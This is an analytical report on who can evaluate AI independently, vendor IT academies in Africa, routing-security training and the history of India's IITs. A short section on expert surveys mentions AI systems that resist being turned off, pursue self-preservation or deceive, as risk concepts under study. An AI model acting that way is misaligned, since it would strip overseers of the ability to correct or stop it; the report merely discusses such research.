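*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what each of ten institutes did in the three exercises. It distinguishes authority over a test's design from control of the computers, data, money and model access the test needs. The institutes that led each exercise had both.

Kenya, the network's only African member, gradually took on more of the design. In the chatbot exercise, its staff marked and analysed the Kiswahili answers. For the agent exercise, they wrote ten tasks, about 6% of the total, on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. But there is no record of Kenya running a model in any of the exercises, and its tasks were scored with Singapore's instruments.

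There is no record of Canada running a model either, so money alone does not explain this division of labour. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that it is impossible to tell from the documents whether Kenya or Canada wanted a larger role. They add that automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in the agent exercise, and that the people best placed to notice this had the least control over the instruments. The chatbot exercise fits this pattern less well, because its automated judge disagreed with human markers most often in Japanese, and Kiswahili was not among the six languages with more than 5% disagreement.

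People who mark a model's answers learn what the lead institute counts as a failure. To apply the same norm later at home, they also need access to models, time and someone who can run the test. The testing tools Inspect and Moonshot are free, so software is not the main obstacle.

Adan and colleagues found a similar gap in some of the twelve African evaluation projects they studied. Hospitals in Malawi, Egypt, Uganda, Ghana and Algeria supplied fetal ultrasound scans for a study led from Barcelona, but researchers elsewhere designed the evaluation and analyzed the data. The study ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card, which the African hospitals could perhaps have afforded, but they lacked the expertise and authority to run the evaluation. By contrast, Sunbird AI in Uganda designed and ran its own speech-recognition tests with a grant from the Hewlett Foundation and about 20 hours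 of processor time.

### Does knowing about AI safety go with worrying about it?

Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about their knowledge of safety concepts and their views on risk for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Of those who knew scalable oversight well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Experts who knew more about it were also less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated.

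These links are fairly weak. The correlation for instrumental convergence was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5% (0.23²) of the variation in that answer. Only about a quarter of the sample knew scalable oversight well, so the 15% figure represents around four people.

The links also don't show that learning the concepts made anyone more worried. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and a job in AI safety would teach someone the vocabulary and surround them with worried colleagues. About 10% of the experts contacted replied, and those interested in safety may have been more likely to reply. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from one programme, the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey.

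Field also ran a small experiment that avoids some of these problems. The survey software randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings. Three warned about the risks of advanced technology, and the fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article on AI that did not mention existential risk. Afterwards participants seemed slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

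This result does not show that courses fail, because a five-minute reading is very different from weeks of discussion. The experiment was also small, since only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With groups that small, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 0.7 points on the five-point scale if the researcher compared only the answers given afterwards. Comparing each person's answers before and after would reduce the noise, but the researcher could still have missed a modest effect.

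*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) nevertheless cites the survey as showing that experts' disagreement "follows partly from their varying exposure" to safety considerations. This citation treats the correlation as a cause and omits the experiment's weak result.

Field does not compare countries. An older survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, includes the region where researchers were undergraduates. In 2016, those who had studied in Asia expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people within about 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it to take about 74 years. These forecasts concern timing, not danger, and predate today's language models. The two groups also differ in much besides what their universities taught.

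### A narrow community with its own priorities

People in the AI safety field, who run these courses, are closer to an epistemic community in Haas's sense than holders of a cloud certificate are. They want to prevent catastrophe, many share a theory of how it could happen, and they have their own standards of evidence. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that ordinary AI research tries to show what a system can do on average, while safety research must show that certain failures will not happen even in the worst case. By that standard, if a system passes 99.9% of its test cases, the failures in the remaining 0.1% matter more than the score.

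In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that the AI safety community sustains itself. They trace its founding ideas to the study of existential risk, effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good) and longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the distant future). Career advice, web forums, forecasting, research and prize competitions bring people in and produce the knowledge the community relies on. Its members then take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, where they influence the wider debate.

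Money can strengthen the effect. Open Philanthropy has funded both courses and research groups that might hire their graduates, which gives a young researcher in Nairobi a reason to study the risks that donors in California care about. Okolo and Raji argue more broadly that companies and research institutions in the leading AI countries have a dominant influence on ethical principles and technical standards, and can crowd out other priorities. Kenya's ten tasks give some idea of what local staff choose to test when they write their own tests, though the organisers had already made fraud one of the exercise's subjects.

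Defenders of AI safety can reply that a donor's motives do not make a warning false. Cloud companies and governments also pay for training that suits them. Concern about catastrophe extends beyond AI safety researchers. In Field's survey of experts, two thirds of whom were academics, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, though the low response rate makes that figure uncertain.

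A better reply is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report written mainly in Beijing. It lists catastrophic and existential risks, including loss of control and deception, among its five main areas of risk, though it treats crime, false information and failures in critical systems as more pressing. One of the report's three leaders is a Cambridge researcher who has long worked on existential risk, so the report is not entirely independent of the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe. But it does suggest that these concerns can appeal to people funded by other sources.

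The critics have a stronger case on how the field checks its own work. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations. The sample was so small that the true share of papers with independent checks could be as high as 28%. One person did the coding, and there was no comparison group from the rest of AI research. Still, a course that taught students to trust these papers would be passing on findings that few outsiders had tested.

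### Which governments pay to train others

The same report includes an index of 24 countries' readiness to govern advanced AI. One of its 130 detailed questions is whether a government, or an institution it funds, has hosted, run or paid for training that covers AI governance, safety or ethics for other countries. The researchers answer yes or no from public evidence.

The World Internet Conference places each country in one of five tiers based on five answers, about training for foreigners, training at home, published guidance, public tools and regular updates. The top two tiers, S and A, require training for foreigners, while a country in tier B may or may not provide it. A government that paid for safety courses abroad but did nothing else on the list would fall into the lowest tier, D, so the tiers can't be used to identify every government that pays for such courses.

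The question also covers a wide range of training. A six-day workshop with one lecture on ethics could get the same "yes" as a year of training in how to test models. Courses funded entirely by private donors do not count toward their country's result, however many foreigners they teach. The answer does not show how many people were trained or which countries they came from. The 24 countries in the index do not include Kenya, whose staff helped write the agent tests.

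## Cisco and Huawei academies: the record of vendor training

AI certificates are too new for anyone to know what their holders will be doing in ten years, but vendor training in computer networking has a longer record. Cisco, an American maker of equipment that directs internet traffic, has taught networking through schools and colleges since 1997, and its Chinese rival Huawei runs a similar programme. Both have added AI courses, but researchers know most about the people who trained in networking.

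### How a vendor academy works

A vendor academy is a company's programme for supplying courses and certificates through schools and universities. The company writes the curriculum, trains the teachers and sometimes provides equipment. The school teaches the course, and students who want the certificate take the company's exam, usually for a fee. The certificate shows employers that its holder can install, run and repair that company's products.

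According to NationSwell's *How Cisco Networking Academy is transforming the lives of learners*, the idea for the academy came when Cisco employees returned to a poor school and found the modern networking equipment the company had donated sitting idle because nobody knew how to use it. Cisco also had a commercial reason to train people, since a company cannot sell many routers in places where nobody can install them. Liu (2014), who wrote a case study of the academy, describes a booming industry that was short of people qualified to build and manage networks.

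Cisco uses common assessments to keep learning consistent across sites. By 2014 it was delivering about a million assessments online every month, according to the Christensen Institute's *Cisco Networking Academy* (2014). Students in different countries who take the same tests may learn the same idea of a properly configured network. DiMaggio and Powell expected this kind of shared training to make organisations more alike.

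Local colleges still have some choice in how they use Cisco's courses. In India, some colleges build them into their degrees and others offer them as extras, and teachers pick the ones that suit their students, according to Cisco (2026). Governments use the academy too. Cisco's *Driving Digital Skills and Innovation in the Middle East and Africa* (2026) describes training for Nigerian civil servants and an agreement with Kuwait Space Academy that covers AI and cybersecurity.

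Cisco's programme began with 64 institutions in seven American states, according to Cisco's *International Day of Learning 2026* (2026). The table compares the programme's present size with that of Huawei ICT Academy. All the figures are the companies' own, from Cisco's *Learning and Digital Skills* and from the foreword to *Technology + Practice* by Wang (2025), a Huawei director.

| | Cisco Networking Academy, fiscal 2025 | Huawei ICT Academy, 2025 |
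|---|---|---|
| Partner institutions | 12,200 | 6,000 universities |
| Learners in a year | 5.3 million | More than 500,000 |
| Teachers | 31,300 instructors | More than 11,000 certified so far |

A "learner" may have finished a long course or only started a short one. Cisco's total of 28 million learners since 1997 also includes people who studied on its website, without a local school. The figures therefore overstate how many people had a teacher who could discuss when a network is safe to use.

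### Cisco's evidence on jobs

In Cisco's career surveys, 97% of students who completed courses aligned with its certificates in fiscal 2025 said the academy had helped them get a job or a place in further education. From surveys going back to 2005, Cisco estimates that 4.8 million students got a new job with the academy's help.

These surveys leave out dropouts, and students with good news may be more likely to reply. In a hypothetical course, 1,000 people enrol, 300 finish and 150 answer the survey. If 97% of the 150 say the course helped, the company knows of about 146 successes among the 1,000 who enrolled. Some of the 146 would have found work anyway, since people who finish a technical course are often the more determined ones.

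We found no independent study that compared academy students with similar people outside the programme. South Africa offers only a rough check. Cisco says it has trained 600,000 people there, yet employers in a 2024 survey said that many computing graduates lacked practical experience and needed more training at work, ITWeb reported. The survey did not separate out Cisco's students, who may have been better prepared than most graduates.

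### Huawei in Kenya and Nigeria

*How Huawei Succeeds in Africa* (Tugendhat, 2020) draws on about 40 interviews held in Kenya and Nigeria in June and July 2018. The interviewees included lecturers, students, officials, and employees of Huawei, its rivals and phone companies. Because the study had no untrained group for comparison, the interviews are better evidence of how the training worked than of what it changed.

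Engineers generally paid for their own Cisco qualifications because employers wanted them. Huawei, which arrived later, looked for independent technicians who already held Cisco certificates and sold equipment to banks and government offices. It subsidised their retraining, discounted their exams and sent its own engineers to help them win contracts. The technicians could then offer their clients both Cisco and Huawei equipment.

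Huawei had less success on campus. The teaching laboratory it opened at Strathmore University in Nairobi in 2013 operated for little more than a year. When Tugendhat visited in 2018, Huawei's branding still covered the walls and chairs, but the university was using the room for IT support. None of the universities Tugendhat visited in either country prepared students for Huawei's certificates, while Cisco's courses were in demand. Students were evidently choosing certificates by what employers asked for, even though Huawei was by then the biggest supplier to the leading phone company in each country.

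Vendor training taught useful but limited skills. When a phone company bought equipment, its staff usually got one to three weeks of training, enough to learn the basics. Kenyan and Nigerian engineers at Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia worked on sales, installation and repairs, while research and development stayed in the companies' home countries. In a survey of people who had taken Huawei's short courses, 30% of the 51 who replied said they had used the skills in a project. Huawei helped with the survey and controlled the mailing list, so nobody can tell how typical they were.

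A manager at a Nigerian phone company complained of losing trained staff to foreign equipment makers that paid more. Most of the local engineers Tugendhat met had moved back and forth among the big foreign firms. Others went into public service. According to Huawei, 30 of the 65 employees who left its Kenyan business in 2016 went to work for the government. John Tanui, the company's former deputy chief in Kenya, went on to run the government's plan for a new technology city. People like Tanui could take a vendor's habits into public purchasing, though Tugendhat did not study whether they do.

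The interviews contain a little evidence on working habits. A former Huawei employee who had moved to Nokia said that Huawei made its staff pass a technical exam on new skills every year, whereas Nokia only encouraged exams. Huawei also taught health and safety to subcontractors, whose work could include putting up towers and installing antennas. Safaricom, Kenya's largest phone company, had sometimes tried to hire these subcontractors directly, but became more cautious after a death in 2017. This is the closest thing in the study to a safety norm. Tugendhat gives no injury rates for comparable crews with and without the lessons, so it is unclear whether they prevented accidents.

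### Huawei and ZTE in Algeria and Egypt

*Unpacking China's Digital Ascent in the Global South* (El Kadi, 2025) draws on interviews with 107 people in Algeria and Egypt between October 2021 and July 2024. They included 25 current or former employees of the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE, and 16 students and instructors from the two companies' courses. El Kadi had worked in Huawei's Algiers office and found many interviewees through contacts there. This gave good access to people who knew the training, but the interviewees were not a random sample.

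By then Huawei had a much stronger presence on campus. It set up five laboratories at Algerian universities under a 2021 agreement with the higher education ministry, and says it trains more than 3,000 young Algerians a year. In Egypt, Huawei and three ministries launched a programme in 2019 that aimed to set up 100 academies, train 200 instructors and certify 4,000 people.

Price helped Huawei compete. Its certificates cost $100 to $500, compared with $200 to $600 for Cisco's, according to engineers El Kadi interviewed. Huawei also gave expensive simulation equipment to universities that produced many Huawei-certified students. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Huawei waived its exam fees while Cisco halved its own, and many of the students El Kadi met chose Huawei. Students who choose a certificate because it is free may readily choose another company's next time.

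El Kadi concludes that the courses mostly taught people to operate Huawei's technology and did little to help local firms develop their own. But the training won the company goodwill among officials. Tugendhat had reached a similar view of Huawei's Western rivals, which also protected their designs, so this limit has more to do with commercial interest than with China.

Neither researcher tested whether the courses made engineers favour Chinese technical standards. El Kadi cites the legal scholars Matthew Erie and Thomas Streinz, who argue that China's influence on data rules spreads through imitation by other governments, Chinese companies' participation in standards bodies, and the equipment itself. They do not include training among these channels. El Kadi also cites a book by Iginio Gagliardone, who compared Kenya, Ghana, Ethiopia and Rwanda and found that Chinese companies worked on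 both open and closed versions of the internet, depending on what the host government wanted.

### Training engineers to secure internet routes

The closest measured parallel to teaching an AI safety norm comes from internet security. The internet consists of thousands of networks that announce to one another which blocks of addresses they can reach. Network operators have traditionally accepted these announcements without checking them, so a mistaken or malicious one can send a hospital's traffic to the wrong place.

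A system called RPKI, short for Resource Public Key Infrastructure, reduces the danger in two steps:

1. The holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record that names the network allowed to announce it.
2. Other networks check announcements against these records and reject any that conflict.

Publishing a record, like testing X-ray software on local patients, takes staff time and guards against a harm that may never happen. The main difference is that anyone can see who has published one.

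APNIC, the organisation that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, teaches engineers to use RPKI. It is not a vendor, so its results are better evidence about security training than about company academies. In APNIC's *Does training impact RPKI usage?* (2021), a trainer compared the number of valid routes, meaning those that matched a signed record, on the day of each of 19 courses held from 2019 to 2021 with the number a week later.

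The number rose after 16 of the 19 courses. But it was rising anyway, from 18,853 at the first course in May 2019 to 71,390 at the last in June 2021, about 109 weeks later:

(71,390 − 18,853) ÷ 109 ≈ 480 more valid routes a week

The median rise in the week after a course was 310. The weeks after training were no better than average, and most were worse. The two largest rises, each of more than 5,000, probably reflect a change in the data, because the total number of routes counted also jumped by about 17,000 in both weeks.

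The courses may still have worked. An engineer may need months to persuade a manager, so a week is too short to tell. Several courses also took place within days of each other, so their results overlap. Most importantly, the totals include networks that sent nobody, which could hide a large effect among the few that did. APNIC acknowledges that it is hard to separate the effect of training from the system's worldwide growth in use.

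The number of invalid routes, which conflict with a record, rose after nine of the courses. APNIC suggests that some networks made mistakes when they set up new records. If so, engineers adopted the practice before they mastered it, which can happen with any norm taught in a short course.

Other evidence is weaker still. *Impact Analysis*, from the Nigerian network operators' group ngNOG, credits the group's 2025 workshops with "measurable results" in routing security, but its figures cover only attendance, by 61 engineers from 38 organisations. *Securing routing for Uganda’s research, education networks* (Tumwesigye, 2020) describes work on one network's security after a three-week workshop. This is a useful example of an engineer applying what a course taught, but one success cannot show how often that happens.

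The three-week workshop taught network engineers in Africa the Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS), a voluntary set of good practices. MANRS's *RPKI Deployment Case Study* page cites an independent study in which 85% of members complied with two of the practices. That is a high rate for a voluntary norm, but networks join because they already intend to comply, and the study did not measure the effect of training.

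A lottery for places on oversubscribed courses would give much better evidence. It would cost little, because APNIC could use the public records to compare how many winners and losers had protected their networks' addresses.

### Why trained engineers still hold back

Some engineers know how to publish the records but cannot. Testart and Wolff (2025), in *The Role of RIRs in RPKI Adoption*, interviewed network specialists from eight organisations, mostly in North America, about their attempts to adopt the system. This small group already supported it, so their difficulties are probably not due to lack of conviction.

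Several obstacles were legal or administrative. In North America, an organisation has to sign an agreement with the regional registry before it can publish a record. One interviewee's employer had been negotiating the terms for at least a year and had largely put off publishing. Other organisations had lost access to their registry accounts when the authorised employee left, or had no complete list of the addresses they held. A discount for long-standing address holders who signed the agreement helped in some cases.

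The engineer at the hospital with the X-ray software could have the same problem. Hospitals sometimes hold their own blocks of addresses, and only the holder can publish the records. She might come home from a course wanting to publish them and knowing how, then find that the login belongs to a colleague who retired in 2019. More training would not help her, but a lawyer and an up-to-date inventory might.

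In August 2025, signed records covered 56% of the address blocks in use under IPv4, the older but still widespread version of the internet's addressing system. Adoption in the region that includes Europe and the Middle East was more than twice as high as in North America. Testart and Wolff report that each regional registry sets its own procedures and fees, which affect how easily networks can adopt the system. A study that compared trained engineers in one region with untrained engineers in another would confuse the effects of training with those of the registries' procedures and fees.

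### Do academies lock countries in?

Critics fear that a country whose engineers know one company's products will have to keep buying them. The Atlantic Council's *Navigating the US-PRC tech competition in the Global South* focuses mainly on equipment, arguing that Chinese companies sell several layers of technology together, which makes it harder to change supplier later. Training could make changing harder still. A Huawei spokesperson told Tugendhat that the company taught students "in the hope that they might become future customers, much like Cisco".

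Cisco's history is the best evidence against a strong version of the claim. Cisco dominated networking certificates in Kenya and Nigeria, and Huawei still won business by retraining the people who held them. Two lecturers and a technician told Tugendhat that this was possible because the technologies were so similar. Cisco (2019) calls its academy's curriculum "vendor-neutral". That is partly marketing, but a student who learns how networks exchange addresses can apply the lesson to any company's router. She would have to relearn the commands and menus.

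Many engineers also work with equipment from several manufacturers. A manager at MTN, Nigeria's largest phone company, estimated that 55% of its revenue came from customers using Huawei equipment, 25% from ZTE and 20% from Ericsson. In June 2018 the Kenyan company Telkom invited bids to train eight to ten engineers on equipment from several suppliers. Huawei's training centre would bid only for courses exclusively about its own products, so Telkom would have had to use another training provider.

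Retraining is also cheap compared with replacing a network. An independent lecturer in Kenya put the usual price of such courses at about $1,200 a week per person. Suppose a country had to retrain 1,000 engineers for two weeks each and pay $500 for every exam:

1,000 × (2 × $1,200 + $500) = $2.9 million

Telecom Egypt borrowed $200 million in 2018 for a new mobile network, in a deal that Huawei helped arrange. The retraining would cost about 1.5% of that sum. That estimate leaves out wages, travel and the mistakes people make on unfamiliar equipment, but even five times the amount would be small compared with the loan.

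Still, retraining technicians costs money. Huawei could afford to subsidise it because it expected to profit from later sales, but a small Kenyan company with a good product could not retrain hundreds of people who know Cisco. Academies may therefore protect large foreign suppliers from local competitors more than from each other.

In Tugendhat's interviews, service contracts looked like a stronger source of dependence than courses. Phone companies had begun to pay equipment makers to run their networks for two or three years at a time. A supplier with such a contract would usually recommend replacing its rivals' equipment with its own. The phone companies also trained fewer of their own staff, because the supplier was doing the work. If training were the main cause of dependence, one would expect them to have become less dependent as they trained fewer people, but they became more dependent.

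Training can weaken the vendor's position. Huawei taught subcontractors to install and maintain equipment, and its employees worried that phone companies would soon hire the subcontractors directly. American Tower Corporation, already a large international firm, started in Nigeria as a Huawei subcontractor and later took over the contracts for one phone company's towers and their power supply.

Host governments can bargain too, with mixed results. Algeria banned imports of mobile phones in 2018, and Huawei responded by opening an assembly plant there with a local partner in 2019. It sent 12 Algerian engineers to China for training. But the plant assembled kits made in China, which Algerian authorities called "disguised import". After the government banned the kits, the plant stopped work in January 2021 and laid off its staff. In Kenya and Nigeria, officials told Tugendhat that they had not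 required foreign companies to reinvest profits locally because they feared driving the companies away.

A government may also give up its bargaining power willingly. In March 2024 Algeria's president ordered officials to award Huawei a contract for a large data centre without an open tender, citing urgency and digital sovereignty. El Kadi advises developing countries to buy from several suppliers and strengthen their own firms, so that they do not replace dependence on Western companies with dependence on Chinese ones.

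The same bargaining is now starting over AI. Huawei has promised to train 30,000 Malaysians in AI, including students and officials, under a plan that fits the country's cloud policy, according to Digital Watch's *Malaysia and Huawei drive AI workforce training push*. Besides a number of training places, a ministry in that position could require that students test two companies' models on the same local data and that universities set part of the exam. El Kadi's account of the Algerian and Egyptian agreements covers laboratories, instructors and certificates, but mentions no such conditions.

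## India's institutes of technology and their four foreign sponsors

In the 1950s and 1960s, India accepted help from countries on both sides of the Cold War to build four engineering universities. The Soviet Union supported the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) at Bombay, West Germany supported IIT Madras, the United States supported IIT Kanpur, and Britain supported IIT Delhi. All four institutes answered to the same Indian government, so differences between them may show what each sponsor contributed.

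These programmes taught mathematics, workshop skills and computing, along with ideas about how an engineer should work and for whom. Safety was not the main content of any of them, so the case is evidence about professional norms in general and only indirectly about safety norms.

India had set a standard for its institutes before the foreign sponsors arrived. A committee on technical education, appointed by the colonial government in 1945, proposed four institutes that would train students to the level of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The first opened at Kharagpur in 1951 with help from several countries. The government then found one country to sponsor each later institute, partly to bring varied ideas into Indian engineering, according to *Aligning India in the Cold War Era* (Bassett 2009). The table uses Bassett's dates and comparisons.

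| Institute | Opened | Sponsor | Aid for equipment and visiting staff (Kanpur = 100) | First digital computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombay | 1958 | Soviet Union, through UNESCO | About 50 | Soviet Minsk II, working from 1968 |
| Madras | 1959 | West Germany | About 50 | IBM 370, 1973 |
| Kanpur | 1960 | United States | 100 | IBM 1620, 1963 |
| Delhi | 1963, from an existing college | Britain | About 33 | Not given |

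The unequal funding makes it hard to compare the sponsors' ideas, because Kanpur's early lead in computing may owe as much to American money as to American teaching. The ratios also come from a study that ended in 1970, and West Germany kept giving afterward. In 1978 a German aid official said Madras had received more scientific equipment from its foreign partner than any other IIT.

### Kanpur and the nine universities

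In January 1961 MIT sent three professors to India to decide whether to help. P. K. Kelkar, Kanpur's first director, impressed them most. He had a doctorate from Liverpool and had planned IIT Bombay with its Soviet sponsors. He had also read the proceedings of a 1957 conference of American engineering deans, who were rebuilding their courses around "engineering science". This approach gave students a thorough grounding in mathematics and basic science and spent less time on the customary practice of each trade.

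MIT could not spare enough people to do the job alone. Professors who went to Kanpur risked falling behind in their research and missing promotion, and their families had to want to go too. MIT therefore formed a consortium with Caltech, Carnegie, Case, Princeton, Purdue, Ohio State, Michigan and the University of California, Berkeley. An outside organisation, the Education Development Center, held the contract with the American aid agency, and the universities supplied the staff.

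The Kanpur Indo-American Program ran from 1962 to 1972. In that time, 122 American academics worked at Kanpur and 47 Kanpur staff trained at the nine universities, according to Leslie and Kargon's *Exporting MIT* (2006). The United States spent $14.5 million and India spent more.

The Americans at Kanpur advised the institute but did not run it. Book Excerptise's *Kanpur Indo-American Program*, an annotated selection from the programme's final report, explains that Indians had full responsibility for administration, so they could change or reject American advice. Kanpur also had to hire its own teachers for every course, because it could not count on visitors to fill gaps in the timetable.

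V. Rajaraman, who taught computing there, lists five changes that came out of long conversations between Kelkar, his colleagues and Norman Dahl, the MIT engineer who first led the American team:

- a common core of courses for all engineering students;
- a sizeable share of humanities;
- semesters;
- letter grades;
- a rule that the most experienced teachers take the core courses.

The other IITs later adopted most of these changes. But the programme was only partly responsible, because Kelkar had already begun moving in this direction. Classes began in 1960, before any American help, with a curriculum that emphasised the engineering sciences. The MIT professors then recommended Kanpur almost entirely because Kelkar shared their views, and two thirds of the Indian teachers he hired had American degrees. This is another selection effect. American aid helped Kelkar do what he already wanted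 on a much larger scale, and he was an ideal "insider proponent" in Acharya's sense.

### The computer and the ten-day courses

Kanpur's first computer, an IBM 1620, arrived on a chartered plane in July 1963. Three American specialists set it up and began teaching 25 first-year students, who stayed late into the night to write programs. By the following spring the computer was available day and night, and every student at the institute was learning to use it.

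The Americans also started ten-day courses in programming and numerical methods for people from other organisations, with practical sessions on the computer. By August 1965, 600 people from 50 institutions had taken one, an average of 12 from each. A trainee who returned to 11 colleagues with the same training had a better chance of changing how they worked than one who returned alone.

Indian staff took over the courses when the Americans left. Some drove ten miles to collect participants from the railway station, and their wives cooked for them. H. N. Mahabala, who taught there, recalled later meeting many computer professionals who had started on these courses, though he was less likely to meet participants who hadn't retained what they learned.

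Rajaraman and Mahabala both spent time at American universities under the programme, but they did not model their careers on those of American professors. At Kanpur they put teaching ahead of specialised research and worked on whatever Indian computing needed. Rajaraman published an introductory programming textbook in 1969.

Kanpur's second computer, an IBM 7044, arrived in 1966 and was soon obsolete. IBM did not help the institute get more software for it. In 1970 a group of undergraduates wrote their own compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions a computer can run. It was the first compiler written in India, and suggests that the students had learned more than how to operate IBM's product.

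IBM's sales in India reinforced the training. By 1974 IBM had supplied 65% of the 217 computers installed in the country, so people who learned on an IBM computer at Kanpur could often use another at work. Bassett warns that the sales and the training could have happened together without one causing the other.

### Workshops at Madras

West Germany offered to build an institute mainly to discourage India from recognising East Germany. *The Establishment of IIT Madras* (Wittje, 2020) recounts that West German officials planned a practical engineering school, while the Indians wanted a research university from the start. The first agreement, signed in 1958, listed nine kinds of workshop, including a foundry and a blacksmith's shop, but no research laboratories. Visitors from MIT found in 1961 that students had to spend six months of their first year and three months of their second on workshop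 practice.

The Germans had trouble finding people to teach this curriculum, because engineers were in demand at home and feared that working in Madras would harm their careers. By August 1963 only eight of the 20 promised staff had joined the faculty, alongside 140 Indian teachers. They were about 5% of the teaching staff, so they could hardly have made German methods dominant. They even relied on textbooks from the Soviet Union and East Germany, the rivals the project was meant to counter.

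Under a second agreement in 1966, West Germany gave India what it had asked for, doubling the planned staff to 40 and committing itself to a research university. It eventually equipped 30 laboratories, but new practices did not always follow. Edith Butenuth came to set up an electron microscope, which stayed in its crates from April 1968 until early 1971. The delay was due partly to heat, vibration and unreliable electricity, and partly to disputes over who had authority over the laboratory.

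In March 1970 another German, Hermann Heitmann, sent a questionnaire to about 300 Indian staff, asking what they thought of the Germans' qualifications, behaviour at work and knowledge of Indian life. The Indian director and the German consulate, which called the survey "politically inopportune", agreed to stop it. The answers would have been rare evidence of how Indian staff judged their trainers.

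### Bombay and Delhi

The Soviet Union gave Bombay experts, fellowships and specialised equipment through UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science. Bombay's first director turned down a Soviet computer in 1961 because it would cost too much. The institute received another, a Minsk II, in 1965, but the Soviet Union and UNESCO took two years to agree on how to pay for the technicians who would install it.

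When the machine finally began operating in January 1968, it could not run programs written in FORTRAN, the language IBM's customers used. Staff had to translate them first, which made it poorly suited to training ordinary users. The head of the computer centre, J. R. Isaac, had a master's degree from Carnegie and had worked for IBM in New York, so even the Soviet-sponsored institute had an American-trained engineer in charge of computing.

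Bassett says much less about Delhi, where the sponsor had the least money. In 1969 a British official noted that many Delhi graduates were leaving for the United States. He considered ways to attract them to British universities instead and doubted that any would work.

### How the institutes came to resemble one another

According to *Toward World-Class Status?*, a World Bank chapter on the IITs, the Institutes of Technology Act placed the five original institutes in a single system. Applicants sat a common entrance exam and chose among the institutes in order of their exam rank. As foreign help ended in the early 1970s, the Indian government took over the funding.

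Teaching at the institutes also became more similar. MIT Libraries' *The Indian Institutes of Technology* quotes a later book in which Bassett concludes that the original five "all converged on a single model, that of MIT". Wittje objects that nobody at Madras cited MIT as the model. He attributes the change there to Indian demands, rivalry among the sponsors and a shift in German foreign policy. Whatever the cause, Madras adopted a more theoretical curriculum and lost the intensive workshop training that had been its sponsor's main contribution.

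Much of the convergence happened because Indian staff moved between institutes. In 1970 Kelkar became director at Bombay and appointed a committee to review the curriculum. It reported in March 1972, when relations between India and the United States were close to their worst and American aid to Kanpur was ending. The committee nevertheless proposed bringing Bombay closer to American practice and requiring every undergraduate to take a computing course. One member, who had trained at MIT, put quotations from MIT's founder and one of its former presidents at the front of the report.

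The Germans had planned to supply the Madras institute with a German computer and their own experts. The institute recruited Mahabala from Kanpur to run its computer centre, and he persuaded the Germans to drop the experts and spend all the money on an IBM computer. When the centre opened in 1973, it had the most powerful computer in India.

India's experience suggests that a host country can keep control while accepting a lot of foreign help. Sponsors could leave a computer in storage for two years or send fewer teachers than promised, but they could not choose department heads at Madras or stop India from turning a workshop school into a research university. Yet many of the Indians who made these decisions had trained in the United States, so Indian control also helped American practices spread.

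This movement of staff makes the comparison between sponsors less useful. In 2008 Bassett counted the Indian-educated professors in ten leading American computer science departments. Eleven had first degrees from Madras, ten from Kanpur, five from Delhi and four from Bombay. West German-sponsored Madras had got its computing staff from American-sponsored Kanpur, so these numbers are weak evidence that West German training was as good as American training for a career in computing.

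### What an engineer was for

Kanpur's founders wanted engineers who would recognise and solve India's problems. After ten years Dahl concluded that the institute had so far been irrelevant to the country's industrial and social progress, "a kind of isolated island of academic excellence". Local companies saw little use for its research. They made things as they always had, or bought a new process abroad together with the knowledge to run it.

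In 1968 an American aid official asked how his agency could orient people towards the West "without educating the personnel away from their own environment". Research that built a professor's international reputation might be of no use to a factory in Kanpur.

MIT helped to build the Birla Institute of Technology and Science at Pilani, in the Rajasthan desert. The industrialist G. D. Birla paid for the institute with support from the Ford Foundation. His American advisers drew on the MIT of the 1930s and 1940s, which put engineering practice first. Students worked in industry for two months after their third year and another six in their fifth, and professors worked alongside them at the companies. Within a few years, 95% of engineering students took part.

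Leslie and Kargon report that Pilani's graduates were more likely than those of the IITs to join Indian firms. Of the first 20 teachers Pilani sent to the United States for advanced training, 16 came back and stayed. The two colleges differed in their students, owners and budgets as well as in their teaching, so the practice scheme may not explain the whole difference. Still, MIT had passed on two ideas of what engineers should do, and Birla chose the one that suited the factories he owned.

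### How many graduates left

Engineers who settle abroad cannot set practice at home, except from a distance. The best available figures cover different groups and periods.

| Group | Share who went abroad |
|---|---|
| Kanpur bachelor's graduates up to 1971 (840 people) | About 25%, for further study |
| Kanpur master's graduates up to 1971 (576 people) | About 20%, for further study |
| Bombay electrical engineering graduates, 1973–77 | Just over 40% |
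| Kanpur's first computer science graduates, 1983 | 15 of the 16 living graduates traced |
| Top 1,000 in the 2010 IIT entrance exam | 36% |
| Top 100 in the 2010 IIT entrance exam | 62% |

The 1983 class was exceptional because nearly half of the country's top 40 applicants had chosen it. None of Kanpur's 111 PhD graduates up to 1971 had taken a job abroad, but only because the strongest candidates had already left for doctorates in America. At Madras, a German adviser reported in 1968 that 50–60% of graduates went abroad and that many later returned as better-paid experts.

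Most IIT emigrants went to the United States, whichever country had sponsored their institute. American law made it hard for Indians to settle there until Congress relaxed the rules in 1965, the year Kanpur's first class graduated. Some Kanpur professors later refused to write recommendation letters to American graduate schools, but the students went anyway.

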